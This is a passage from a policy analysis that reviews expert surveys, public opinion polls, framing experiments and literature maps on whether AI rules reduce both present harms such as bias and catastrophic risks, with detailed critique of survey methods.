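In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked experts about the effects of measures. Had they asked what laboratories should do, the answers would also have reflected each measure's cost, its fairness and respondents' views of what companies owe the public. They invited 303 experts, and 76 (25%) took part. The panel included specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination and bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

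Uuk and colleagues drew 27 measures from the literature. Respondents rated how strongly they agreed that each would be effective against four risks from general-purpose AI: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, CBRN weapons, and harmful bias and discrimination. They also judged whether the measures were technically feasible and picked a top ten.

Turning these ratings into labels requires a cutoff, such as 60% of respondents agreeing that a measure is effective. Ratings for bias can then represent present harms, and ratings for CBRN weapons can represent catastrophic risk.

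- If both ratings exceed the cutoff, the experts perceive the measure as synergistic.
- If only one does, they perceive it as independent.
- If neither does, the measure gets no label.

Three measures stood out. More than 60% of the experts rated each one effective against all four risks, and more than 40% put it in their top ten. The same three had also done very well in 2023.

| Measure | Effective against each of the four risks (Uuk and colleagues) | Laboratories should do it (Schuett and colleagues) |
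|---|---|---|
| Reports of safety incidents, with sharing of security information | Over 60% | 96% for incident reports |
| Outside audits of models before release | Over 60% | 98% |
| Risk assessments before release | Over 60% | 98% |

The threshold for the top tens is lower than it looks, because if every expert had picked a full ten of the 27 measures at random, each measure would have appeared in 37% of the selections on average.

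It is harder to establish whether discrimination specialists and weapons specialists favour the same measures, because Uuk and colleagues published the effectiveness ratings for all 76 experts together and split only the top tens by field. At a cutoff of 60%, a measure passes if 46 experts rate it effective, even if the other 30 all reject it and include every specialist in discrimination. A measure could therefore be labelled synergistic for its supposed effect on bias without convincing anyone who studies bias. Conversely, weapons specialists might value a measure that the rest of the panel dismisses, and it would then be labelled independent or get no label.

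The cutoff also makes the labels fragile. Even if the 76 respondents were a random sample, which they weren't, a result of 60% would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Two measures rated 63% and 57% for bias could get different labels although the difference means little.

The same name can also cover two measures, as "watermarking" did in the pause letter. An expert rating audits may imagine an auditor who compares a model's answers about men and women when the risk is bias, and one who tries to extract a recipe for nerve gas when the risk is CBRN weapons. Readers can't use ratings of "audits" to distinguish a law that funds one kind from a law that funds both.

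The 2024 ratings for bias also cover only part of the discrimination problem, because they concern chatbots and other general-purpose models. Software that screens job applicants or scores loans is often built for that one task, so the ratings don't show what experts think of the same measures when applied to these programs.

### Why a high rating is not an effect

If every specialist on the panel had agreed that outside audits reduce both bias and the danger of CBRN weapons, that would be good evidence of what specialists believe, and it could help a coalition form. It would be much weaker evidence that audits reduce either, because the experts were mostly predicting. Schuett and colleagues could find only one of the three best-known laboratories, OpenAI, that had announced plans for outside audits of its models, so few people had seen such audits work.

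Agreement among experts is stronger evidence when they reach it independently. Noemi Dreksler of the Centre for the Governance of AI worked on both surveys, and both drew their measures from the published literature, which many respondents had read and some had written. If a well-known paper is wrong about audits, many of its readers will be wrong in the same way, and adding more of them to the panel won't fix that.

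A respondent's general approval of a measure can also influence how they rate it against each risk. A complete response to the 2024 questionnaire includes 108 effectiveness ratings (27 × 4). Someone who has spent years campaigning for audits may agree that they work against every risk without weighing each one, and their general approval would then look like evidence of synergy.

Researchers can check beliefs about discrimination sooner than beliefs about mass-casualty weapons. They could compare lenders' rejection rates by race before and after an audit, or between audited and unaudited lenders. They can't count AI-enabled pandemics in the same way, so the best available evidence would be indirect, such as whether audited models reveal less dangerous information to testers. Ratings of 70% for bias and 70% for weapons therefore don't deserve equal confidence, even when the same people gave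 them.

### What the surveys of 2025 and 2026 add

Later surveys cover parts of the question in more detail, but experts in the 2025 and 2026 surveys didn't rate named measures risk by risk.

The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) was more specific. It contained 98 statements about a single kind of rule, the threshold at which a duty begins, and a public consultation accompanied it. Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They also wanted several types of threshold, because the point at which a system needs closer scrutiny may differ from the point at which a company should pause development. This preference is relevant to measures meant to reduce both present harms and catastrophic risk, such as the audit rule in the pause letter's follow-up paper, which relied on more than one criterion.

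*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a Delphi study for RAND, a US research institute. In this method, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and revise their views after seeing the group's responses. The 24 experts, all based in the United States, considered legal and policy measures against cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Because the study covers only catastrophic harms, it can show which measures experts think make catastrophe less likely, but not how those measures affect present harms. The method also encourages experts to converge, which is useful for advice but may hide a minority's warning about side effects.

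The largest recent study, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, covers both present harms and catastrophic risk but doesn't rate individual measures. It reports the survey of 272 experts that Hung and colleagues used to rate how vulnerable each sector is. The experts judged 24 risks under two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organizations take no further steps against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts. The experts expected these efforts to make harms less severe, but still put the likelihood of catastrophic harm above 10% for five risks: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralization of power.

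Three of those five sound more like the concerns of people who campaign against present harms, which makes the two agendas harder to separate. Someone who thinks unemployment could become catastrophic would also count a rule that protects workers as reducing catastrophic risk. The rule's label may then change from "independent" to "synergistic" even though its expected effects on workers stay the same.

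The probabilities also call for caution. The experts' estimates for all 24 risks stayed above 5%, which would put the chance of at least one catastrophe above 70% if the risks were independent. The risks overlap, so the implied total is lower, but people who judge risks one at a time often give estimates that look odd when combined.

The paper on the same study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), concludes that governments need instruments such as regulation, liability, mandatory insurance and monitoring, because companies in a race can't be expected to bear costs that now fall on the public. This economic argument is reasonable, but the ratings don't show which instrument would work, since the experts judged the mitigations together.

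In 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, surveyed 350 experts, who named regulatory capture as a top concern. They feared that AI laboratories would gain power over the governments meant to oversee them. This is a reason for caution about the 2023 results, since nearly half of the respondents to that survey worked at laboratories. Their enthusiasm could mean that people close to the technology see its dangers clearly, or that the survey's statements included little that their employers would object to.

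Later evidence about company practice supports some of that suspicion. In 2023, 86% of respondents wanted laboratories to have an internal audit team, and 79% wanted a chief risk officer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies on such points. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and eight on executive risk officers. The median score for risk governance as a whole was 20%, and scores ranged from 7% for Cohere to 49% for Anthropic. Some companies may have auditors whom their safety policies don't mention. Still, broad agreement among experts, including the companies' own staff, was evidently not enough to make these posts common.

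### Questions that could reveal a conflict

A survey can't show which measures reduce one risk but increase another unless its scale lets respondents rate a measure as harmful. Someone who disagrees that a measure would reduce discrimination may mean that it would change nothing or that it would make discrimination worse. In Uuk and colleagues' survey, written comments provided some of what the ratings missed, with respondents mentioning loss of privacy, exclusion, inequality and advantages for large companies as possible side effects.

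A scale with negative scores and a midpoint that means "no change" would separate the two meanings. Suppose 100 experts judge the imaginary country's rule on keeping records of every user for five years. Their answers here are invented.

| Expected effect of the rule | Catastrophic risk | Present harms |
|---|---|---|
| Reduces it | 70 | 10 |
| No change | 25 | 30 |
| Increases it | 5 | 60 |

If researchers had asked only whether the rule reduces each kind of harm, they would have recorded 70% agreement for catastrophic risk and 10% for present harms, and classified the rule as independent. The negative ratings show that most respondents consider it conflicting. Researchers should publish the full distribution as well as the average. If half the experts rate a measure +2 and half rate it −2, the average is zero, which hides their disagreement.

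Each question also needs a baseline, a period, and a measure with a stated actor, duty and scope. MIT's scenarios supply something like a baseline, and Uuk and colleagues supply named measures, but neither study has both. Researchers could show half the respondents the rule with a five-year limit and the other half a version with a 30-day limit for flagged accounts. If the second version gets better ratings for present harms, the time limit is the clause that causes the conflict. The comparison also tests whether respondents read the details.

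A control question could detect respondents who rate a measure highly for every risk. For example, screening synthetic DNA orders may make it harder to build a pathogen, but it can't make hiring software fairer. If many respondents rate it effective against discrimination, their other ratings for discrimination deserve less trust.

Surveys need separate questions about cost and priority. Uuk and colleagues asked about technical feasibility, but a technically feasible measure can still require all of a country's inspectors. The top-ten lists show which measures experts value, but respondents could choose one measure without taking money from another. A better question would ask each respondent to divide ten inspectors among several programmes. Someone who rates both security inspections and tests of hiring software as effective might still assign nine of the ten to one of them, and the answers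 would show how far the two communities disagree about priorities.

Researchers would also have to recruit deliberately from both communities and publish the ratings by group. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of experts probably favoured people they already knew. They recommend adding specialists in science and technology studies and in industries such as aviation, and surveying the public separately. Each group would need about 80 people to give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 60% and 80% approval at the usual 5% significance level. There may not be 80 specialists in CBRN weapons who also understand AI policy and have time for a questionnaire, so researchers might have to ask about fewer measures in longer interviews.

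Finally, surveys should include some questions whose answers researchers can later check. An expert who expects incident reports to help could also estimate how many wrongful refusals a regulator will reverse in the first two years, or how many serious model weaknesses companies will report. Researchers can then give more weight to the experts who came closest, though good estimates of wrongful refusals wouldn't prove that someone can judge the chance of a catastrophe.

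## Public opinion polls on AI rules

Pollsters usually ask people whether they support a rule, and rarely ask which harms they expect it to reduce. Polls can therefore show whether a rule has enough voter support for a coalition to win, but not whether it reduces both present harms and catastrophic risk. Since 2025, pollsters in the United States and Britain have found majorities for almost every AI rule they have asked about. It is much harder to tell whether these majorities want the same thing and what they would give up for it.

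### Support for particular measures

Many of the American polls cover testing before release. Gallup surveyed US adults in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that works on American competitiveness in technology. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems, 48% wanted the government to do it, and 37% wanted each company to test its own, though people could evidently choose more than one.

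Two polls from June 2026 went into more detail. The polling company Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults for its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) and published the main results in *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters and published the poll's full wording in *AI Toplines* (2026). The institute also takes positions on AI policy, and in *AI Policies Under the Microscope*, written when Congress was considering its 2023 proposals, it favoured explicit limits on how capable AI systems may become.

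| Measure | Pollster | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must publish safety test results for their most powerful systems | Verasight | 89% support |
| Independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment | Verasight | 89% support |
| Federal power to block a risky system | Verasight | 80% support |
| Guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems | AI Policy Institute | 86% agree, 6% disagree |
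| No AI smarter than humans until companies can demonstrate control | AI Policy Institute | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
| Safety tests before release, by law | AI Policy Institute | 71% support, 13% oppose |
| Protection for whistleblowers at AI companies | AI Policy Institute | 69% support, 14% oppose |
| Required government review instead of voluntary review | AI Policy Institute | 65% to 22% |

The AI Policy Institute's two highest figures come from questions that asked people whether they agreed with a statement, without giving an opposing argument. For the laws on testing and whistleblowers, the institute also gave the opponents' main argument, and support was lower. None of its 35 questions concerns bias, privacy or labels on synthetic media. Liability appears only in answer options that would hold users solely responsible for illegal activity. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute and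 its critics were closest to agreement on labels and developers' responsibility, so the poll is of little use to anyone trying to revive that agreement.

Measures for workers get less attention, although Gallup (2026) found in June that 66% of 3,152 adults supported on-the-job programmes to teach AI skills.

In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, which both study AI and data, commissioned a survey of 3,513 UK residents. The fieldwork took place in November 2024, according to NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. Respondents could have had almost any law in mind when they said this. The Ada Lovelace Institute later asked specifically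 about an independent regulator for AI, and 89% were in favour, according to Mr Branding's *Only 44% Of UK Public Trust Tech Companies* (2025), a blog post that reproduced the findings.

The public is much less optimistic about AI than AI experts are. In a 2024 Pew survey reported by The Next Web (2026), 17% of the public expected AI to be good for the country over the following two decades, compared with 56% of experts. But both groups support outside checks. In a 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues, 98% of experts wanted outside audits, and in Verasight's poll, 89% of respondents supported independent review.

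### One ban, two levels of support

The AI Policy Institute asked voters about a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than existing ones, to last until research proved that stronger systems would be safe. It described the ban the same way in two questions and changed only the alternative.

| Alternative to the ban | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
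| No regulation of AI systems, with users responsible for illegal activity | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Required safeguards against extreme risks such as bioweapons and loss of control | 21% | 66% | 13% |

Of the voters polled, 63% preferred the ban to no regulation, and only 21% preferred it to safeguards. At least 42% therefore preferred the ban to no regulation but not to safeguards. A campaigner for the ban could accurately cite the first figure and an opponent the second. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets the first result mainly as a rejection of no regulation, which seems right.

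Polls on a pause vary similarly. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which had organized the pause letter, found that just under two-thirds of American adults favoured an immediate pause until developers had proved advanced AI safe. About a year later, Quinnipiac University offered four choices. According to El Balad's Arabic news report *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, 30% wanted to pause the development of powerful AI so that its safety could be assessed, 47% to slow it down, 14% to continue at the current pace and 5% to speed up. Some people who would support a pause if asked only about that probably prefer a slowdown when offered one. But the sponsors, dates and questions all differ, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the Future of Life Institute's sponsorship. The two questions about a ban are better evidence of a wording effect,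 because one organization asked both in the same two days.

How a poll recruits people can also affect its results. The AI Policy Institute used online panels that people join voluntarily, and its stated margin of error of 4.2 points doesn't account for how those people might differ from everyone else. The institute reports that the pollster YouGov got similar results when it repeated some of the questions in 2023. The British survey and the AP-NORC poll, run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, used panels recruited by random sampling, which reduces this problem.

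### Where the parties agree

In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Similar shares of both parties thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control and to protect workers. Democrats gave more weight to the environment, and Republicans to economic growth and competition with China.

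The AI Policy Institute's report describes partisan differences on AI as negligible and gives the widest gap in its survey as 11 points, on export controls, but its toplines contain wider ones. Given the choice between a ban and no regulation, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans picked the ban, a gap of 17 points. Democrats were also 15 points more likely to reject a local data centre even if its AI came with safeguards. The gap on the off switch was only five points, 88% to 83%. The survey had roughly 350 people from each party, so a gap has to reach about 10 points before it is unlikely to be due to chance. The parties appear to agree on keeping AI under control and to disagree about prohibition.

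Polls by groups that favour regulation often emphasize Republican support, because Republican politicians are the ones they need to persuade. In May 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, found that 71% of Republican voters preferred mandatory testing, 17% voluntary testing and 12% no testing, according to The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026). The AI Policy Institute claims in a heading that every oversight measure it tested had at least 65% support among Republicans. But only 61% of them preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones, and 49% supported shared standards with other countries.

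People who agree on a rule may still disagree about who should enforce it. *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reported on a February survey of 5,119 adults. It found that Democrats are now more doubtful than Republicans that the government can regulate AI effectively, a reversal of the earlier pattern. A Democrat who wants mandatory tests may not want this administration to run them. Many adults also distrust rules written by companies. Verasight found that 43% thought regulations drafted by the industry were designed mainly to benefit the companies, while 9% thought they were designed mainly to protect the public.

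Voters were less enthusiastic about pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. Only 16% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents would bar states from regulating AI, while 50% would let states act until Congress does and 20% would let states set their own rules.

### Do people with different worries want the same rules?

The most important question for sorting measures is whether people who fear discrimination or job losses support the same rules as people who fear a catastrophe. Pollsters could find out by asking each respondent about both kinds of worry and publishing support for each measure by type of worry. The AI Policy Institute asked whether people were more excited or concerned about AI, but not what concerned them, so its data cannot be used to compare the two groups.

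Other pollsters have asked about each worry separately. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computers, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, 54% that it would increase inequality and 33% that it would cause human extinction. The parties differed most on inequality, which worried 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans. Extinction worried 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans.

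If the results of both polls hold for the same public, most adults who see a high risk of extinction and most who don't must support independent review of powerful systems. Of every 100 adults, 33 see a high risk and 89 want the review, which leaves 11 who don't support it. Even if all 11 were among the 33, the other 22 would still support review, or two-thirds of that group. If all 11 were instead among the 67 who don't see a high risk, 56 of the 67 would support it, or 84%. The calculation is much less informative about required government review, which 65% preferred to voluntary review, because anywhere from none to all of the 33 could support it.

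Gallup comes closest to a direct comparison. It asked whether people trust AI to make fair and unbiased decisions, and 31% did at least somewhat. Among those who wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security, 30% trusted AI, compared with 56% of those who put speed first. Distrust of AI's fairness is associated with support for rules, but the same people may also fear that AI will escape control.

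The wording of the Gallup question makes people's reasons for supporting AI rules even harder to separate. Someone worried about a leaked medical record and someone worried about a runaway system can both want to keep rules for "AI safety and data security". Vigers and Lall note that the poll did not explore which rules people had in mind. The result has been useful to groups with different aims. A body focused on technological competition helped produce the poll, and Public Citizen (2026), a consumer organization, cited it in a memo calling for a crackdown on large technology companies.

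The AI Policy Institute's data-centre question bundled reasons in the same way. It asked voters to choose between no local data centre and one whose AI systems were subject to safeguards, which might include security standards, transparency rules, protection against extreme risks and retraining for workers. Of those voters, 47% accepted the data centre and 38% refused it. This looks like the agreement without shared reasons that Stix and Maas wanted, but they also wanted a concrete policy, and the question only listed what the safeguards might include. The poll offers no way to estimate how many of the 47% would still accept the data centre if a legislature dropped the retraining.

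### What large majorities hide

Poll respondents may support two measures without noticing that they conflict. Suppose 80% of the imaginary country's voters want AI companies to know exactly who uses their models, and 80% want strict limits on the personal data that companies keep. At least 60% must want both. The rule that makes companies keep records of every user's identity for five years would satisfy the first demand and violate the second. The poll results don't show how voters who want both would react to that rule.

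Real polls contain similar overlaps. Gallup found that 80% would keep the rules even if AI developed more slowly, and that 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% held both views. Gallup also asked about the trade-off directly, and only 9% chose faster development with fewer rules. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll that offered a similar choice, in which 8 in 10 preferred careful development and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Change Research, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 1,741 registered voters, who also chose regulation even if the United States might lose its lead.

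These questions ask people to choose between rules and speed. A regulator with few inspectors has to choose between reducing present harms and reducing catastrophic risk, and the questions don't cover that choice. AP-NORC came close by asking about both human control and protection for workers. About 8 in 10 respondents called each extremely or very important, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). But they rated each priority separately, so they didn't have to choose between them.

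The AI Policy Institute's earlier paper did make respondents choose, and they favoured a focus on "More dangerous but unknown threats" over "Weaker but known threats" by 46% to 22%. The wording largely determines this result, since few people would prefer to work on the weaker threat. It also leaves no option for someone who thinks a known threat, such as biased decisions, does great harm. It would be fairer to ask people, as a survey of experts could, to divide ten inspectors between two named programmes.

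Results differ when polls ask voters to rank AI against other political issues instead of asking whether they approve of AI rules. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken around the beginning of June 2026. In that poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Since 25% thought extinction was likely but didn't rank AI highly, only about 2% did both, and most of the 6% probably had other reasons for ranking it highly. The sample contains only about 180 people who ranked AI highly, and the poll predates the attack on Hugging Face in July. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that concern rises more when campaigners talk about nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damaged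 mental health, than when they talk about extinction.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract people?

The critics of the pause letter feared that warnings about extinction would draw attention away from harms already happening. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024 to test whether this happens to individual readers. The experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), had 10,800 participants in total, and nobody took part twice. The first had 3,000 Americans in February, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June.

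Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One group read about existential risks from AI, one about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and one about AI's benefits. Each of these groups read five headlines with short opening texts, while the fourth group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome is within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

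Warnings about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The distraction hypothesis predicts that the same warnings would lower people's ratings of immediate risks.

| Rating of immediate risks | Experiment | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
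| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values upwards because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few will look significant by luck. Six of the seven changes go against the hypothesis, though only one is significant after the adjustment.

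The exception is a 0.42-point fall in perceived impact in the second experiment, which just missed significance and did not recur in the third. Based on the published figures, the third experiment's effect plausibly lies between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4 on a ten-point scale. That is decent evidence against a large distraction effect, although the second experiment also included Britons and had each person rate fewer statements. Participants in the third experiment also rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones and about equal in impact.

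Supporters of AI safety have sometimes read too much into this study. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the online forum *LessWrong*, took it to show that the claim that long-term risks distract from present ones is simply false. In the University of Zurich's press release (2025), Hoes made the narrower claim that discussing long-term risks does not automatically reduce attention to present ones. Her participants read five headlines and answered questions soon afterwards. Years of news coverage or the real incidents of 2026 could have a different effect.

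The ratings also share a weakness with most polls, since a participant can give both kinds of risk a high score. A ranking would better test whether concern about extinction distracts from present harms, because a person who moves extinction up must move something else down. Some of the experiments included a ranking task, and the second measured support for AI policies. The main article reports no results for either, but Hoes and Gilardi deposited their data for others to analyse.

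Legislatures have to choose which AI risks to spend their time on. Voters might keep rating discrimination 8 out of 10 through a year of warnings about extinction, while a committee cancels its hearing on hiring software to hold one on superintelligence. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could not detect that kind of change in a legislature's agenda. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, accepts that their result counts against the idea that such warnings simply distract individuals from present harms, but leaves open how institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention are affected. It contrasts the result with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

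*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyzes the argument that talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, which then crowd out work on present harms. Anyone who makes this argument has to show that talk of extinction caused investment to rise and that the extra investment took attention from present harms. The release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the talk. Comparing a legislature's agenda before and after the warnings of 2023 would have the same problem, because ChatGPT had also given legislators new present harms to discuss. A more convincing study would track staff, budgets and hearing time in several legislatures that learned of ChatGPT at the same time but heard very different amounts about extinction.

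## Maps of research papers and laws

Several teams have sorted thousands of research papers and laws by the risks they cover. Their maps show which problems AI ethics and AI safety have in common and which risks lawmakers write about. They are less useful for deciding whether a particular measure is synergistic or conflicting.

### Two collections of papers

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers published up to July 2025. For AI ethics, they took all 1,775 papers from the proceedings of the field's two main conferences since 2018. Because AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, they extended an earlier collection of peer-reviewed papers with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints, for a total of 1,780. The laboratories include Google Research and Meta as well as organizations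 that focus on catastrophic risk, so the AI safety papers include a good deal of ordinary engineering work on reliability.

To compare the subjects, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew up categories of risk and mitigation for each field and revised them over three rounds. Ethics has 60 risks and 79 mitigations, and safety has 56 risks and 70 mitigations. One of the two researchers then read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three categories, first using only the categories of the paper's own field and then using those of both fields. They counted an ethics paper that received a safety category as a sign of overlap. The annotator saw the papers and categories in random order to reduce bias, but nobody repeated the coding independently.

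Some topics belong almost entirely to one field. Racial disparity, facial recognition and recourse (a way for people to challenge a decision) came up only in the ethics papers, while the safety papers alone covered catastrophic risk and backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave). But both fields raised concerns about models that nobody can interpret, misleading benchmarks, undisclosed training data and weak governance, and their mitigations also overlapped.

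| Shared mitigation | Typical work in AI ethics | Typical work in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Learning human values | Finding out what diverse groups of people value | Training models on human feedback |
| Preventing misuse | Deepfakes used for impersonation | A much larger body of work on attacks against models |
| Auditing and documentation | Tests for bias; data sheets | Risk assessments; structured arguments that a system is safe |
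| Explaining models | Justifying decisions about people | Tracing computations inside a model |
| Interaction between people and AI | Harm to people who use AI agents | Harm from agents that act on their own |
| Mathematical foundations | The trade-off between fairness and accuracy | Formal properties of agents |

Papers on the same topic can support different policies. Among researchers who study explanations of AI systems, many in AI ethics would welcome a law requiring banks to tell rejected applicants why they were refused, while many in AI safety would welcome a law giving inspectors access to a frontier model's internal workings. Neither law would achieve what the other does, yet papers supporting either one would fall under the same heading. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find a similar difference over governance, which ethics researchers mostly treat as a way to assign liability and safety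 researchers as a way to make systems technically reliable.

### How often each field discusses the other

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also examined how researchers treat the other field in their papers. They had OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna score each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement measures how directly the paper addresses the other field's positions, from never mentioning them to making them its central topic. Integration measures how far it combines the two fields' concerns. A score of 3 or 4 counts as high, and the combinations of high and low scores on the two scales give four modes. They excluded nineteen papers that had no full text online.

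| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Disengagement between AI ethics and AI safety accounts for 95.4% of all the papers. Ethics researchers were more than four times as likely as safety researchers to write confrontational papers, for example by arguing that fears about loss of control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack. Safety researchers more often mentioned ethical concerns alongside their own without discussing the ethics field's arguments.

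To check the model's scores, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh themselves scored the 172 papers it had first assigned to the three rare modes and 100 random papers from the disengaged group. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Agreement was mediocre, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons where the scores differed and changed their own scores when the reasons convinced them. This raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62. The lower figures better reflect how well the model matches an independent reader, because the reviewers had read its arguments before settling on their final scores.

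The check on the disengaged papers was also limited. If one in every hundred papers the model labelled disengaged was actually engaged, there would be about 34 more engaged papers, which is more than the whole confrontational group.

The word "disengagement" suggests more hostility than the scores can establish. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but the scoring applies it to every paper that says little about the other field. Someone who writes about bias in a medical scanner has no particular reason to bring up runaway AI. About a quarter of the ethics papers and 40% of the safety papers refer to the other field, mostly in passing.

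### Agreement among the few who engage

GPT-6.1 Sol, another OpenAI model, made 1,254 codings of the 163 papers outside the disengaged group, each recording a risk or mitigation that a paper discussed and its writers' stance on it. The writers endorsed the risk as serious or the mitigation as worthwhile in 70.9% of codings, accepted it only under certain conditions in 26.3%, described it without taking a position in 1.4%, and contested it in 1.4% (about 17 codings).

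Researchers mostly write about the mitigations they favour, so this near-unanimity may overstate how much they agree. An ethics researcher who recommends bias audits and ignores rules on computing power adds an endorsement to the total and no objection. Only 17 codings are contested, which is odd given that 32 of the papers are confrontational. The writers may be disputing which risk should come first and how to describe it, rather than whether it exists. Or the model may have missed some of the criticism, since nobody compared its codings with an independent reader's.

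The conditional endorsements matter more for legislation, because a condition that one community insists on has to be written into the rule. The most common theme across the 163 papers, found in about three-quarters of those from each field, is that claims about safety need better evidence. Ethics researchers complain that benchmarks often don't define what they measure, and safety researchers complain that tools for reading a model's beliefs may detect something else. Both groups could support public money for better tests, but they would then have to decide what to test.

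Papers can share a concern about discrimination without working on a remedy. Between 42% and 50% of the papers in the three rare modes discuss discrimination, exclusion or toxic output as a risk, compared with 35% of disengaged papers. But only 18% to 25% work on fairness methods, compared with 30% of disengaged papers. The individual differences aren't statistically significant, although they point the same way in all three modes. A joint bill drafted from this literature might cite discrimination as a reason for the law more often than it imposes duties to address it.

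Attention to public oversight is uneven as well. Among the bridging papers, 13 of the 38 from AI safety (34%) discuss the knowledge and legal authority that public overseers need, but only 1 of the 21 from AI ethics (5%) does. Among the confrontational papers from AI ethics, 7 of 26 (27%) take up the subject. This theme includes auditing and incident reporting, which were both on Arnold and Toner's list of measures for both camps. The groups are small, and across all 163 papers Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no theme on which the two fields differed significantly. Still, ethics researchers who discuss oversight seem to do so mostly while criticizing the safety field.

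### Safeguards that interfere with each other

Researchers in both fields objected or attached conditions most often when discussing whether technical protections work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote a 2021 review of language models by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, who noted that methods for reducing toxic speech had biased models against marginalized groups. This can happen if a filter that removes text containing slurs also removes posts in which members of a group describe the abuse they receive, so the model learns less about how those people write.

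The three labels would miss this conflict, because toxicity and bias are both present harms. Suppose that in the imaginary country such a filter spares 900 people a year serious abuse but causes 300 others to get poor service. ΔH combines these effects into a net −600, which hides the 300 people who are worse off. ΔP is zero, and the filter counts as independent.

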